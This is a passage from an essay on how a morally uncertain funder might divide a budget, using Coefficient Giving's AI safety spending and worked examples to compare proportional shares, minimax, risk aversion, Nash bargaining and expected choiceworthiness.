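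Coefficient Giving's AI funding has grown quickly. It committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, including $352 million in August alone (*We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, 2026). It directed over $1 billion across all causes in 2025 (*2025 Letter from the CEO*, 2026), so this AI work received around a third of the total if both figures count money in the same way. The technical AI safety team's own giving grew from $46 million to $157 million between 2024 and 2025. As late as March 2026, chief executive Alexander Berger warned that AI giving might not rise dramatically that year.

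Anyone's credence in a moral view is unlikely to have risen that quickly. Coefficient Giving attributes the growth to the prospect that transformative AI will arrive soon and the need to prepare organisations for a possible wave of new donations, which are judgements about facts and opportunities. AI spending also doesn't measure the share of upside-focused views, because preventing a catastrophe could be worth the money for the sake of people alive today.

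The organisation's two accounts of itself are also in some tension. It says it doesn't compare worldviews on a single shared scale, yet Berger writes in his letter that it tries to equalise the good done by an extra dollar within cause areas and sometimes across them. When those causes belong to different worldviews, this requires a comparison between the worldviews. Berger also writes that the organisation still faces some "zero-sum budget decisions across worldviews and funds".

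The donors make the final decision. In an earlier update, Good Ventures explained that it had itself decided to support fewer causes, rather than leaving the choice to Open Philanthropy's staff, because supporting so many had overstretched its leaders. It expected to miss significant opportunities as a result. Some shares are also set in blocks. GiveWell (2025), which evaluates charities for how cost-effectively they save and improve lives, announced that Coefficient Giving's board had reserved money for GiveWell's recommendations in 2026. Neither practice gives each worldview a share equal to its credence.

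### Credence as a share of the budget

Kaczmarek and colleagues define strict proportionality as the view that someone with x% credence in a moral theory should use x% of her resources as that theory recommends. In their example, Jane is torn between funding deworming pills for distant children and soup kitchens near her home. Dividing her fortune according to her credences seems natural, and neither project interferes with the other.

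If the funder gives each view a share of the budget proportional to her credence in it, she doesn't need k, the exchange rate between her two views. A view in which she has 0.1% credence gets only 0.1% of the money, however high the stakes are on that view. Dividing one view into ten versions doesn't change their combined share, so proportional shares avoid the counting problem that undermined My Favourite Theory. But an unlikely view on which little is at stake also keeps its full share, even when the money could do far more elsewhere.

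In the invented example, 60% of the budget would go to survival work and 40% to suffering-prevention work.

| | Upside-focused view | Downside-focused view |
|---|---|---|
| 60% on survival work | +6 | −3 |
| 40% on suffering-prevention work | 0 | +2 |
| Total | +6 | −1 |

On the downside-focused view, the funder has made the world worse than if she had spent nothing, because that view's share does 2 points of good and the other share does 3 points of harm. The good and harm would balance only if suffering-prevention work received half the budget.

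A defender of proportionality could answer that each view still influenced the outcome in proportion to its credence. On the downside-focused view, the score would have been −5 if all the money had gone to survival work and 5 if it had all gone to suffering prevention, so a score of −1 is 40% of the way from −5 to 5. On the upside-focused view, a score of 6 is likewise 60% of the way from 0 to 10. But a person who held the downside-focused view would still have preferred the funder to keep the money.

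If survival work had no effect on suffering, however, the scores would be 6 and 2, and both views would benefit in proportion to their credences. With these credences, separate budgets would still leave the downside-focused view better off overall as long as spending the whole budget on survival work would do less than 3⅓ points of harm.

Separate budgets also neglect projects that are second-best on every view. Suppose the broadly accepted work were much better than in the original example, scoring 9 on the upside-focused view and 4.5 on the downside-focused one. The grantmaker in charge of the upside-focused share would still choose survival work, which scores 10 on that view, and the grantmaker in charge of the downside-focused share would still choose suffering prevention, which scores 5 on that view. Neither would be making a mistake, since each controls only one share, but the scores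 for the whole budget would remain 6 and −1. Putting all the money into broadly accepted work would give 9 and 4.5.

Kaczmarek and colleagues describe the same problem in a case where Jane has equal credence in two views about creating people. On one view, a programme that leads to two more births is excellent and a contraception programme that prevents two births is equally bad. On the other, the values are reversed. If she gives half her savings to each programme, the effects cancel out. On both views, though, bed nets against malaria would do some good. Kaczmarek and colleagues conclude that she should give everything to bed nets, and they keep proportional shares only as the starting point for a bargain between the views.

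Separate budgets could cause similar waste in AI funding. A present-people view might justify campaigning against a long pause in AI development, while an upside-focused view might justify campaigning for one. A foundation that gave each view its own budget could end up paying for both campaigns. The spending would be much less likely to conflict if one budget funded a project to protect people from AI-assisted fraud and the other funded a project to stop AI systems from threatening one another.

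Dividing money between factual beliefs is harder to defend than dividing it between moral views. If two grantmakers share the same values but disagree about whether an AI pause would backfire, the funder can judge a campaign for a pause by its expected value. She has no reason to fund the campaign and its opponents in proportion to her confidence in each. Worldviews mix values with factual beliefs, so giving them separate budgets can easily preserve a disagreement that evidence or arithmetic could settle. Open Philanthropy recognised this in 2018, when it asked how far to treat worldviews as agents with different goals and how far as factual beliefs with probabilities.

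Proportionality also doesn't help when a choice can't be divided. Kaczmarek and colleagues point out that someone with 10% credence that it's right to push a man in front of a runaway trolley to save two others can't push him 10% of the way.

### Minimax and risk aversion

Minimax, the rule of making the worst possible loss as small as possible, can explain why a funder would divide her money even when every pound achieves as much as the last. Her loss is the difference between what she achieves and what she could have achieved if she had known the truth. Suppose project A would do between 0 and 30 points of good with the whole budget, and project B between 0 and 10. If she puts a share x into A, the worst cases are that A achieves nothing and B would have achieved 10, a loss of 10x, or that B achieves nothing and A would have achieved 30, a loss of 30(1 − x). These losses are equal when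 x is 75%, and any other division makes one of them larger.

So minimax leads to diversification even with linear returns. But the shares depend on each project's best imaginable case, which is usually a guess, and do not depend on the projects' probabilities. The rule also requires a common unit for comparing losses. If the funder applies the rule to her two moral views, with k = 1, she gets the following losses.

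| Division of the budget | Loss if the upside-focused view is correct | Loss if the downside-focused view is correct |
|---|---|---|
| All survival work | 0 | 10 |
| 60% survival, 40% suffering prevention | 4 | 6 |
| Half survival, half suffering prevention | 5 | 5 |
| All broadly accepted work | 6 | 2 |
| 29% survival, 71% broadly accepted work | 4.3 | 4.3 |

The last division has the smallest worst-case loss, and it gives nothing to suffering-prevention work. It would still be best by this rule if her credence in the upside-focused view were 99% instead of 60%. So minimax may justify hedging, but it doesn't justify giving each view a share that matches its credence.

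Risk aversion comes closer. Suppose the funder is choosing between two projects, and she knows that exactly one of them will do any good. She thinks there is a 60% chance that it is the first. If she values the good she does by its logarithm, so that each doubling counts for the same amount, she should choose the share s that maximises

0.6 ln(s) + 0.4 ln(1 − s).

The first project gets exactly 60% of the budget. Its share stays at 60% even if one project would do a thousand times as much good as the other, because with a logarithm, multiplying a project's effects only adds a constant to the total. This gives proportional shares without any exchange rate, but it requires a particular kind of risk aversion, on which doing no good is infinitely bad. If she valued good by its square root instead, and the two projects were equally effective, the first would get 69%. The logarithm is also undefined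 when one view's total is negative, as it is under the 60/40 split in the invented example.

It is also doubtful that someone who gives for the sake of others should be averse to this kind of risk. Suppose a donor can either fund a programme with a 70% chance of saving two people and a 30% chance of saving nobody, or save just one of them, chosen by a coin toss. If she values outcomes by the square root of the number of lives saved, she would narrowly prefer to save one for certain, because 0.7 × √2 is about 0.99. But that choice would lower each person's chance of survival from 70% to 50%. Open Philanthropy says it is neutral towards risk, so it can't rely on this justification anyway.

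### Trades that fixed shares miss

Giving each view the same amount every year can waste money, even when projects don't interfere with one another. *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification* (Sempere, 2023) shows this by using the grants a foundation makes and the ones it turns down to infer limits on how much it values one cause relative to another. In the paper's illustration, one year's grants imply that a unit of good in the first cause is worth between 0.2 and 0.6 units in the second. If the opportunities change the next year but the budgets don't, the new grants may imply a range that doesn't overlap with the previous year's.

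For example, suppose an extra $100,000 would buy either 10 units of progress on survival or 2 on suffering prevention this year, and either 4 on survival or 8 on suffering prevention next year. The foundation could move $100,000 from suffering prevention to survival this year and move the same amount back next year. Survival work would gain 10 units and lose 4, and suffering-prevention work would lose 2 and gain 8. Both would end up 6 units ahead, so the foundation doesn't need to know how a unit of one compares with a unit of the other. By keeping its yearly budgets fixed, the foundation gives up an improvement that both sides would accept.

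In this example, the two views could get the same result without trading if the suffering-prevention fund saved $100,000 for next year and the survival fund borrowed $100,000 against next year's budget. Open Philanthropy's 2018 plan let each bucket choose whether to spend or save its money, which addresses part of the problem, but not borrowing. In the plan, the organisation also suggested deals between worldviews, such as giving long-termist buckets more if the risk of civilisation collapsing turned out to be above one level, and less if it was below another. Still, it had practical reasons to keep budgets fairly stable: staff need to plan, and grantees need reliable funding.

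Sempere regards such repairs as hacks. If the two sides negotiate an exchange rate, it may depend on how stubborn each is or how well each bargains. He suspects that a funder would often do better to ask herself how much she values outcomes in different areas and then maximize the total value. This is good advice if she just hasn't thought about it enough. But it assumes a common scale, and many people want separate budgets because they have thought about it and still can't find one.

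He also concedes that current estimates aren't good enough to identify these trades reliably, especially for speculative work on the long-term future. He argues that a foundation with tens of billions of dollars could afford to improve them, probably for less than $10 million. That would be cheap for such a foundation even if it found only a few trades, but a donor who gives $1 million could not afford it.

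### One donor's budget or the whole field's

The shares discussed so far divide one funder's money. She might care more about how the whole field divides its money, since the people she wants to help have no reason to care who pays.

Suppose other donors spend $90 million a year on survival work and $10 million on suffering prevention, and our funder has $1 million. If she splits her own budget in proportion to her credences, she gives $600,000 to survival work and $400,000 to suffering prevention. If she instead wants the field's total to match her credences, suffering prevention should receive 40% of $101 million, or $40.4 million. It has only $10 million, so she should give it her whole $1 million, even though she thinks the upside-focused view is more likely to be correct. She would have no reason to fund survival work unless her budget exceeded $50 million a year.

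By the same reasoning, if her credence in the downside-focused view were 5%, she would think the field already spent too much on suffering prevention and would give all her money to survival work. A small donor who cares about how the whole field's money is divided will nearly always give everything to one view, because her gift is too small to close the gap between the current division and the one she favours. She funds the view that has less money than she thinks it deserves, whereas My Favourite Theory would have her fund the view she finds most likely.

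Open Philanthropy considered a version of this idea in 2018. If a foundation found two worldviews equally appealing but learned that 99% of the world's philanthropy followed one of them, it might have reason to favour the other. Under MEC, it would have reason to do so only if the neglected worldview still had better opportunities for the next dollar. Under field-wide proportionality, the imbalance is itself a reason to fund the neglected worldview.

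One difficulty is that donors have different credences. For example, two donors might each have $50 million to divide between survival work and suffering prevention. One thinks survival work should get 60% of the total, and the other thinks it should get 20%. If each divides her own money accordingly, the first gives it $30 million and the second $10 million, so it gets 40% of the total. If each instead tries to bring the total to the split she prefers, the first gives all her money to survival work and the second gives all hers to suffering prevention, so survival work gets half. Each donor then funds only one view, as a partisan would, even though she finds both plausible. If their projects conflict, they also spend more money working against each other than if each had divided her own money.

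The funder must also decide which spending to count as part of the field. If she counts what AI companies spend on making their products follow instructions, alignment to users' wishes may look well funded and everything else neglected, whereas almost any work on AI looks neglected if she counts all philanthropy. She should also consider how other donors will respond, since they may move their money out of a field she has entered. Her $1 million is unlikely to affect them much, but a funder that commits over $1 billion in a year largely determines the division of money that smaller donors respond to. When Good Ventures narrowed its giving, it hoped other donors would take up some of the opportunities it left.

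The field-wide approach has an advantage for people who can't divide their contribution among causes. A researcher who would struggle to spend 40% of her career on suffering prevention can check whether 40% of researchers work on it, and join them if fewer do.

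## What would moral views agree to if they bargained?

Two views that each control part of a budget can sometimes both gain from a deal. In the funder's example, spending 60% on survival work and 40% on suffering-prevention work is worth 6 on the upside-focused view and −1 on the downside-focused view. Several mixtures of survival work and broadly accepted work are better than this on both views, but which mixture is best depends on the view. Bargaining theory, which economists use to study negotiations between people, offers ways to choose one.

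### The Nash bargaining solution

The standard solution comes from the mathematician John Nash, who published it in 1950. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt adapt it to moral uncertainty by imagining that each moral view has a representative who wants the highest possible score on that view. If the representatives fail to agree, they get the disagreement point. Suppose the funder has credences p₁ to pₙ in n views, and the disagreement point is worth d₁ to dₙ on those views. The representatives then agree on the option A that maximises

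(c₁(A) − d₁)^p₁ × (c₂(A) − d₂)^p₂ × … × (cₙ(A) − dₙ)^pₙ.

No representative accepts less than the disagreement point, so only options at least that good on every view are eligible.

Multiplying the gains favours deals that divide them evenly. Kaczmarek and colleagues compare a deal that raises the scores on two equally credible views by 4 each with a deal that raises them by 2 and 6. The gains add up to 8 either way, but their product is 16 for the even deal and 12 for the uneven one.

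Nash proved that when the parties have equal power, this is the only solution that satisfies four conditions:

- Scale invariance: multiplying all of one party's scores by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, doesn't change the agreement.
- Pareto optimality: no available option is better for one party and at least as good for everyone else.
- Symmetry: parties in identical positions do equally well.
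- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: removing an option that the parties would have rejected anyway doesn't change the agreement.

Equal power would give a view with 1% credence as much influence as one with 99%, so Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use each view's credence as the exponent on its gain. If the upside-focused view had 60 representatives and the downside-focused view had 40, all with equal power, the product would contain the upside-focused gain 60 times and the downside-focused gain 40 times. The option that maximises this product also maximises the product with exponents of 0.6 and 0.4. Splitting a view into identical copies makes no difference, because the copies' exponents add up to the original one. Bargaining therefore avoids the counting problem that undermined My Favourite Theory.

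The fourth condition is the most controversial. R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa suggested in 1957 that a change in the best outcome a party could hope for also changes its "levels of aspiration", which may change the bargain. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think this is about as plausible for moral theories as for people. A rival solution by Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky replaces the condition with another, so someone who favors bargaining still has to choose a theory of it.

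Because of scale invariance, the funder doesn't need k, the exchange rate between her two views. If we multiply every downside-focused score by a million, every product becomes about 251 times larger, so the same option has the largest product. But she does need to know how large the differences between options are within each view, and each view has to judge gambles by expected value. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt don't know how to include views that treat risk differently, a limitation they say MEC shares.

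### Two opposed options, and a third

Suppose a donor is dividing a budget between two projects and splits their credence between two moral views, with p₁ in a view that favours the first project and p₂ in a view that favours the second. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show that if the disagreement point is the worst available outcome on each view, the bargain gives each project a share equal to the credence in the view that favours it. If the first project gets a share s, the first view's gain is s times the difference in value between the projects on that view, and the second view's gain is 1 − s times the difference on its own scale. The bargain maximises the product of these gains, each raised to the power of the credence in that view. The differences in value only multiply this product by a constant, so the donor has to maximise s^p₁ × (1 − s)^p₂, which is largest when s equals p₁.

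The logarithm of that expression is p₁ ln(s) + p₂ ln(1 − s). A donor would maximise the same quantity if she had the particular kind of risk aversion that leads to proportional shares, so bargaining makes her act as if she were averse to moral risk. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider this a drawback of bargaining, for reasons involving coin tosses.

Adding a third option can completely change the result. In another of their examples, one option is worth 1 on the first view and 0 on the second, another has the reverse values, and a third is worth 0.7 on both. If failing to agree is worth 0 on both views, the bargain selects the third option alone whenever credence in the first view is between 0.3 and 0.7.

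If a point were worth the same on both views, MEC would select the third option over the same range of credences. The two procedures differ outside that range. At a credence of 0.8 in the first view, MEC would put the whole budget into that view's favourite, whereas the bargain would put a third there and two-thirds into the compromise.

### The moral marketplace

Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, imagines a person dividing her money and time among representatives of different moral views, in proportion to her credence in each, and letting them trade. Lloyd develops a similar idea in *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, and a 2025 paper by Plant, Lloyd and Patrick Kaczmarek calls it the moral marketplace. If the representatives make no deal, each spends its own share, so the disagreement point is the proportional split.

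Plant uses AI risk in an example where the representatives have nothing to trade. Someone has 60% credence in total utilitarianism, which prioritizes preventing existential risks such as unsafe AI, and 40% in a present-people view, which prioritizes helping the global poor. Plant supposes that money spent on either cause hardly affects the other. Each representative therefore does best by spending its own share, and 60% of the money goes to existential risk. If AI safety work also did a lot for people alive today, the representatives might instead agree on a project they both valued.

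Jane's choice between a fertility programme, a contraception programme and bed nets, which Kaczmarek and colleagues call Procreation, shows how a trade works. If she gives a share f to fertility, c to contraception and m to bed nets, the results are worth 10f − 10c + 3m on total utilitarianism and −10f + 10c + 3m on anti-natalism, the view that creating people is wrong. With equal credence in both views, her proportional split cancels itself out, so the disagreement point is 0 on both. The product of the gains is

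(10f − 10c + 3m) × (−10f + 10c + 3m) = 9m² − 100(f − c)²,

which is largest when all the money goes to bed nets. Both views then score 3.

When credences are unequal, the representative of the view with more credence may refuse to put all the money into the compromise. If Jane had 70% credence in total utilitarianism, the proportional split would score 4 on that view and −4 on anti-natalism. The utilitarian representative would reject spending everything on bed nets, which would score only 3. But under the proportional split, the 30% spent on contraception would cancel out an equal amount spent on fertility, so both sides would gain by moving some money to bed nets. The marketplace would give about 66% to bed nets and 34% to fertility, which would score 5.4 on total utilitarianism and −1.4 on anti-natalism.

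Plant discusses a more extreme case, in which one side has £1,000, the other has £1, and their favourite projects cancel out. Plant thinks the richer side might prefer to ignore the poorer one, and each would then spend its own money. But if both sides think a third cause is nearly as good as their favourite, each can gain by moving £1 to it, because those two pounds would otherwise cancel out.

Sometimes one party has no reason to make a deal or to refuse it. Kaczmarek and colleagues describe George, who could spend his savings on his dream car or on bed nets that would save a child's life. He mostly believes a commonsense morality that permits either, but has some credence in Singer's demanding view. The commonsense representative doesn't mind how its share is spent, and the Singer representative has nothing to offer for it. Kaczmarek and colleagues conclude that George may either give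 everything or give only a share equal to his credence in Singer's view and spend the rest on the car. This is more lenient than MEC can be when the stakes on the demanding view are high.

When a choice can't be divided among the representatives, Kaczmarek and colleagues suggest giving each one a lottery ticket, with a chance of winning equal to the credence in its view, and letting them trade before the draw. In their example, ten giraffes are trapped in one mineshaft and 20 canaries in another, and a flood is coming. Blocking one shaft saves all the animals in it and drowns all those in the other. Leaving both shafts open saves more than half of each group. On Singer's view, the animals count equally. On Shelly Kagan's, a canary's life is worth a quarter of a giraffe's. If a giraffe's life counts as 1 and the two views have equal credence, the lottery has an expected value of 15 on Singer's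 view and 7.5 on Kagan's. Leaving both shafts open is worth 16 and 8, so the representatives agree to do that instead.

When no deal removes the element of chance, the person could hold the lottery or choose the option it would be most likely to select. Kaczmarek and colleagues leave the choice open. One of them finds it plausible to give a 10% chance to pushing a man in front of a trolley if one has 10% credence that pushing him is right, while another finds this "wildly unattractive".

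If the funder's budget is indivisible and she chooses the likeliest result, a representative can lose by making a deal, which the marketplace is meant to prevent. Without a deal, the lottery gives survival work a 60% chance and is worth 6 on the upside-focused view. Both representatives can gain by agreeing on new odds, and the marketplace would give broadly accepted work about a 58% chance and survival work 42%. But if the funder then picks the likelier project, the whole budget goes to broadly accepted work. That is worth only 4 on the upside-focused view, less than the 6 its representative would have got by refusing to negotiate.

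### The funder's bargain

If the budget is divisible, suppose the funder puts a share s into survival work and the rest into broadly accepted work. The results are worth 4 + 6s on the upside-focused view and 3 − 8s on the downside-focused view. Compared with the proportional split, the gains are 6s − 2 and 4 − 8s, so the upside-focused representative accepts only shares above a third and the downside-focused representative only shares below a half. The expression

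(6s − 2)^0.6 × (4 − 8s)^0.4

is largest when s is about 43%. The following table gives the result for three disagreement points. The scores in it are for the upside-focused view first and the downside-focused view second.

| Disagreement point | Its scores | Survival work | Broadly accepted work | Scores of the bargain | Survival work's share without the broadly accepted option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
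| Proportional split | 6, −1 | 43% | 57% | 6.6, −0.47 | 60% |
| Worst available outcome on each view | 0, −5 | 33% | 67% | 6, 0.33 | 60% |
| Doing nothing | 0, 0 | 0% | 100% | 4, 3 | 30% |

In the marketplace itself, survival work gets 42% instead of 43%, because Kaczmarek and colleagues use the credences to set the ownership shares and then let the representatives bargain as equals. None of these bargains funds suffering-prevention work unless broadly accepted work is unavailable.

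In that case, giving survival work more than 50% of the budget would leave one of the views worse off than doing nothing would. Of the remaining options, the upside-focused representative prefers 50% and the downside-focused one prefers 0%. They settle on 30%, which is 60% of the way from 0% to 50%. With either of the other disagreement points, survival work gets 60%, as it would if the views had separate budgets.

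Survival work is worse than doing nothing on the downside-focused view, but this affects the bargain only if doing nothing is the disagreement point. Suppose doing nothing also scored −5 on that view, perhaps because suffering was about to spread anyway, and all other scores stayed the same. Survival work would no longer be a sign-flipping option. The first two bargains would not change, since neither depends on the score for doing nothing. But if doing nothing were the disagreement point, survival work's share would rise from zero to a third.

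When one view considers an intervention more harmful, bargaining can leave that intervention's share of the budget unchanged or even increase it. Suppose survival work scored −500 on the downside-focused view instead of −5. If the representatives bargained from the worst available outcomes, survival work would still get exactly a third of the budget, because the greater harm would also lower the disagreement point. If they bargained from the proportional split, its share would rise from 43% to 49%, because failing to agree would be much worse for the downside-focused representative, who would concede more to avoid it.

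In real negotiations, the party with the most to lose from a breakdown often does badly. It's hard to see why a morally uncertain person should give one of her views less influence because it has more to lose. If she learns that an option is, according to one of her views, a hundred times as harmful as she thought, that seems to be a reason to do less of it.

Bargaining responds more gradually than MEC to small changes in credence. If the funder's credence in the upside-focused view fell from 60% to 55%, MEC would move her whole budget, while bargaining from the worst available outcomes would reduce survival work's share only from 33% to 25%.

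Whether bargaining favours broadly accepted work more than MEC does depends on the disagreement point. MEC puts the whole budget into this work when the credence in the upside-focused view is between 33% and 57%. Bargaining does so between 40% and 64% if the disagreement point is doing nothing, between 20% and 40% if it is the worst outcomes, and only between about 31% and 34% if it is the proportional split. The last range is narrow because the representatives already own their shares and have little to gain from a complete compromise.

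The funder never has to supply an exchange rate between the two views' values, but each bargain implies one, set by how much each view gains. The Nash solution always maximises expected choiceworthiness when k equals the ratio of those gains. If bargaining starts from the proportional split, the gains are 0.6 and 0.53, so k is 1.125, the value at which MEC rates survival work and broadly accepted work equally. Starting from the worst available outcomes gives the same ratio. If bargaining starts from doing nothing, the gains are 4 and 3, so k is 1.33, at which MEC also prefers broadly accepted work.

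### Choosing the disagreement point

When two companies negotiate, there is usually a fact about what will happen if they don't agree, which is called the disagreement point. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that moral theories negotiate only metaphorically, so there is no such fact about them. The two suggest choosing whichever disagreement point leads to a satisfactory theory of how to act under moral uncertainty. They consider three options: the lottery from the parliament, the worst outcome on each view, and doing nothing.

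The lottery and the proportional split are both worth 6 and −1 in the funder's example, but only because returns are linear. Lloyd gives the example of someone with 60% credence that she should give to global health and 40% that she should give to future generations. Suppose the value of health spending grows with the square root of its share, while the value of the other spending grows linearly. Global health would get about 50% of the money if the representatives bargained from the lottery, and 43% if they bargained from the worst outcomes. A view that gets most of what it wants from a small share has less reason to insist on a large one. If each representative already owns its share, though, global health keeps its 60%, because neither side can gain without the other losing.

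Ownership gives a clear reason for starting from the proportional split, since each view can always do at least as well as it would with a separate budget. One weakness of the analogy with property is that, in most real markets, owners aren't entitled to use what they own in ways that seriously harm others. The downside-focused representative could compare survival work to polluting its land and argue that the other side should have to buy permission before starting. Negotiations would then begin from doing nothing, and survival work would get no money.

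Doing nothing is a natural starting point for a funder who hasn't yet spent anything. It also fits the common belief that people need a better justification for causing harm than for failing to do good. But it isn't always clear what doing nothing means. It could mean keeping the money for next year, spending it on a holiday, or choosing whatever would be best ignoring morality, and the moral views may rate these options very differently.

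The worst-outcome point is easy to calculate but sensitive to proposals nobody would fund. Suppose the funder receives the useless application that scores −5 on the upside-focused view and 0 on the downside-focused one. The worst outcome on the upside-focused view is now lower, which weakens its representative's bargaining position, and survival work's share falls from a third to nothing. Range normalisation has the same problem. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest fixing both by counting only options on the Pareto frontier, but that remedy has the same limits here.

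Survival work can therefore get anywhere from 0 to 43% of the budget, depending on which disagreement point she picks, and bargaining theory doesn't determine that choice. She could pick the one that gives the result she finds most reasonable, but then she wouldn't learn much from the bargain.

### When bargaining is fanatical

A view can't gain power in these bargains by multiplying all its scores by a large number. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show that bargaining can still be fanatical if the disagreement point is in the wrong place. Suppose a person has credence p₁ in a likely view that favours option L, and p₂ in an unlikely view that favours option U. The bargain puts everything into U if

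p₂/p₁ > [(c₁(L) − c₁(U)) / (c₁(U) − d₁)] × [(c₂(U) − d₂) / (c₂(U) − c₂(L))].

For example, suppose the credences are 99% and 1%, each view gives its favourite option 10 and the other option 0, and disagreement is worth 0 on the unlikely view. The second bracket then equals 1, and the first is less than 1/99 if disagreement is worth less than −990 on the likely view. In that case, the likely view's representative is so keen to avoid disagreement that it accepts the unlikely view's favourite option, which it considers 10 points worse than its own.

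This can't happen with two options if the representatives bargain from the worst available outcomes or from the proportional split, since each project's share then equals a credence. It could happen if they bargained from doing nothing and the likely view regarded inaction as a catastrophe that either project would prevent. Some people think about AI in much this way. But if all the options would prevent the catastrophe, its size seems irrelevant to the choice between them.

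Bargaining from doing nothing also gives unlikely views a veto. If the funder has 99% credence in the upside-focused view and 1% in the downside-focused one, survival work would get about 99% of her budget if the representatives bargained from the proportional split, 98% if they bargained from the worst outcomes, and only 36% if they bargained from doing nothing. However small her credence in the downside-focused view, its representative would never accept more than 37.5% for survival work, because anything above that is worse than doing nothing on that view. If she gave even one-in-a-million credence to a third view on which every project was worse than doing nothing, for instance because she owed the money to her family, the representatives couldn't agree to fund anything.

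Kaczmarek and colleagues say bargaining gives principled grounds for avoiding fanaticism, because everyone has to accept the outcome. Their own disagreement point supports this claim, since a view with a one-in-a-million credence starts with a millionth of the money. But when the disagreement point is doing nothing, such a view has power because everyone must consent.

Bargaining between moral views also doesn't prevent fanaticism within each view. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give the example of Heiyau, who is almost sure that insects can't suffer but knows that about ten billion billion of them are alive at any time. She decides to devote nearly all her time and money to them because so much suffering is at stake if she is wrong. If her doubt is about what insects feel, it is factual rather than moral. A representative who believes that all suffering counts would calculate an expected value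 and might spend its entire share on insects. An upside-focused representative could likewise spend its share on a project with a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing extinction. Bargaining limits how much money such a project gets, but gives the representative no reason to prefer a more reliable one.

### Splitting a budget or tossing a coin

Bargaining can recommend splitting a budget even when returns are linear, which seems to explain why many morally uncertain donors want to divide their money. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt object that in such cases it recommends a weighted coin toss just as strongly. Bargaining compares options by their expected value on each view, and a 60/40 split between survival work and suffering prevention has the same expected value on each view as a 60% chance of giving everything to survival work and a 40% chance of giving everything to suffering prevention.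 They doubt that people who want to split their money would be equally happy to let a coin decide where all of it goes.

They illustrate the difference from MEC with two options. Under option A, a coin toss decides which view gets 2 points and which gets 1. Option B always gives the first view 2 points and the second view 1. The person has equal credence in the two views, and disagreement is worth 0 on both. If a point is worth the same on each view, MEC ranks the options equally. Bargaining favors A, which gives each view an expected 1.5 points. When each view's expected points are raised to the power of its credence and multiplied together, the product is 1.5 for A and about 1.41 for B. Yet however the coin lands, one view ends up with 2 points and the other with 1, as under B.

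A gives both views a fair chance. That might be a reason to prefer it if the views were people, but moral views have no claim to a fair chance. The person choosing wants to avoid acting wrongly, and the coin doesn't seem to help her do that.

One defence is that if many donors toss weighted coins, their combined gifts will be divided roughly in proportion to their credences. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt reply that this uses a theory of moral uncertainty to solve a coordination problem between donors. The defence also doesn't help a funder large enough to determine most of a field's spending. Lloyd isn't sure that he shares the intuition against tossing a coin. Kaczmarek and colleagues say the marketplace avoids the objection, because a person can act on the most likely outcome instead of randomising. That avoids the coin toss, but it doesn't explain why dividing the money would be better than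 tossing.

The objection is much weaker when returns diminish. If two projects don't interfere and the value of each grows with the square root of its share, a 60/40 split gives the first view 77% of the most it could get and the second 63%. The coin toss gives them only 60% and 40% in expectation, so both representatives prefer to divide the money. But MEC also divides the money in such cases, so bargaining has no special advantage here. If returns really are linear, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suspect that the intuition in favour of splitting is mistaken.

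### Bargaining and MEC

In their 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively ranked bargaining below at least one version of MEC, the one that normalises each view's scores by their spread and so, like bargaining, needs no prior exchange rate. They considered the two about equally good at ignoring useless options and thought bargaining somewhat more resistant to fanaticism. They preferred MEC because of the coin-toss objection and because a bargain can depend on whether the representatives negotiate over decisions together or one at a time. They still tentatively called MEC superior in the summary of a 2023 working paper. In the version published in 2024, they write that bargaining is not obviously superior, but "neither is it clearly inferior". Plant tentatively prefers bargaining, largely because it allows people to divide their resources and limits the power of unlikely views.

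A funder's confidence in her estimate of k is a good reason to choose one procedure over the other. If she were convinced that a point on the downside-focused view was worth four on the upside-focused view, MEC would move her whole budget to suffering-prevention work. The Nash solution would give that work nothing from any of the three disagreement points, because scale invariance prevents her estimate of k from affecting the result. This is an advantage if she thinks no exchange rate exists, but a drawback if she has good reasons to believe in one.

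## Does the answer change when decisions are taken together?

So far the funder has made one decision about one budget. Real funders make many, and they also choose what work to do and how to treat the people around them. Bargaining between moral views over these choices one at a time can give a different result from bargaining over all of them at once. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call this the problem of small worlds. A small world is a model of a single choice, and a grander world is a model that includes several.

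### Jenny's two choices

In their example, Jenny faces two unrelated choices. She can kill one person or let two others die, and she can give $1 million either to work on extinction risk or to local homeless people. She splits her credence equally between total utilitarianism and a common-sense view. Under total utilitarianism, killing one is slightly better than letting two die, but where the money goes matters far more. Under the common-sense view, helping homeless people is slightly better, but killing is much worse than letting die. The table lists the utilitarian score first.

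| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Fund extinction-risk work | 10, −10 | 9, 9 |
| Help homeless people | −9, −9 | −10, 10 |

If the views bargain over each choice separately, starting from the worst outcomes, each of two opposed options gets a chance equal to the credence behind it. Jenny therefore tosses one coin to decide whether to kill and another to decide who gets the money. The utilitarian view has 1 point at stake in the first choice and 19 in the second, but this makes no difference because each bargain covers only one choice. Each of the four combinations has a 25% chance, so the expected score is 0 on both views. One combination, killing one person and helping the homeless, is 18 points worse on both views than letting two die and funding extinction-risk work.

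If the views bargain over both choices together, each can concede the choice where it has 1 point at stake and win the one where it has 19. They agree that Jenny should let two die and fund extinction-risk work, which scores 9 on both views. She would do the same with any credence in utilitarianism between 5% and 95%.

The trade needs no intertheoretic comparison. The utilitarian representative only has to know that, on its own view, the money matters 19 times as much as the killing. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt say that bargaining responds to stakes in the sense that a representative gets its way on the choices that are unusually important on its own view.

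This also limits the case for giving each view a proportional share of a budget. Kaczmarek and colleagues say that Jane should divide her fortune between deworming pills and soup kitchens, but they assume that both of her views consider the gift high-stakes compared with any other decision she will face. If one view cared much more about her choice of career, its representative might give up some of the money to get its way on her career.

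### Why MEC can take choices one at a time

MEC avoids the problem when the choices are separable, meaning each view's score for a combination is the sum of its scores for the parts. The expected choiceworthiness of the combination is then also a sum, so choosing the best option in each case produces the best combination. If a point is worth the same on both of Jenny's views, killing gains 0.5 expected points on the utilitarian view and loses 9.5 on the common-sense view, while funding extinction-risk work gains 9.5 and loses 0.5. She reaches the same answer whether she considers the choices separately or together.

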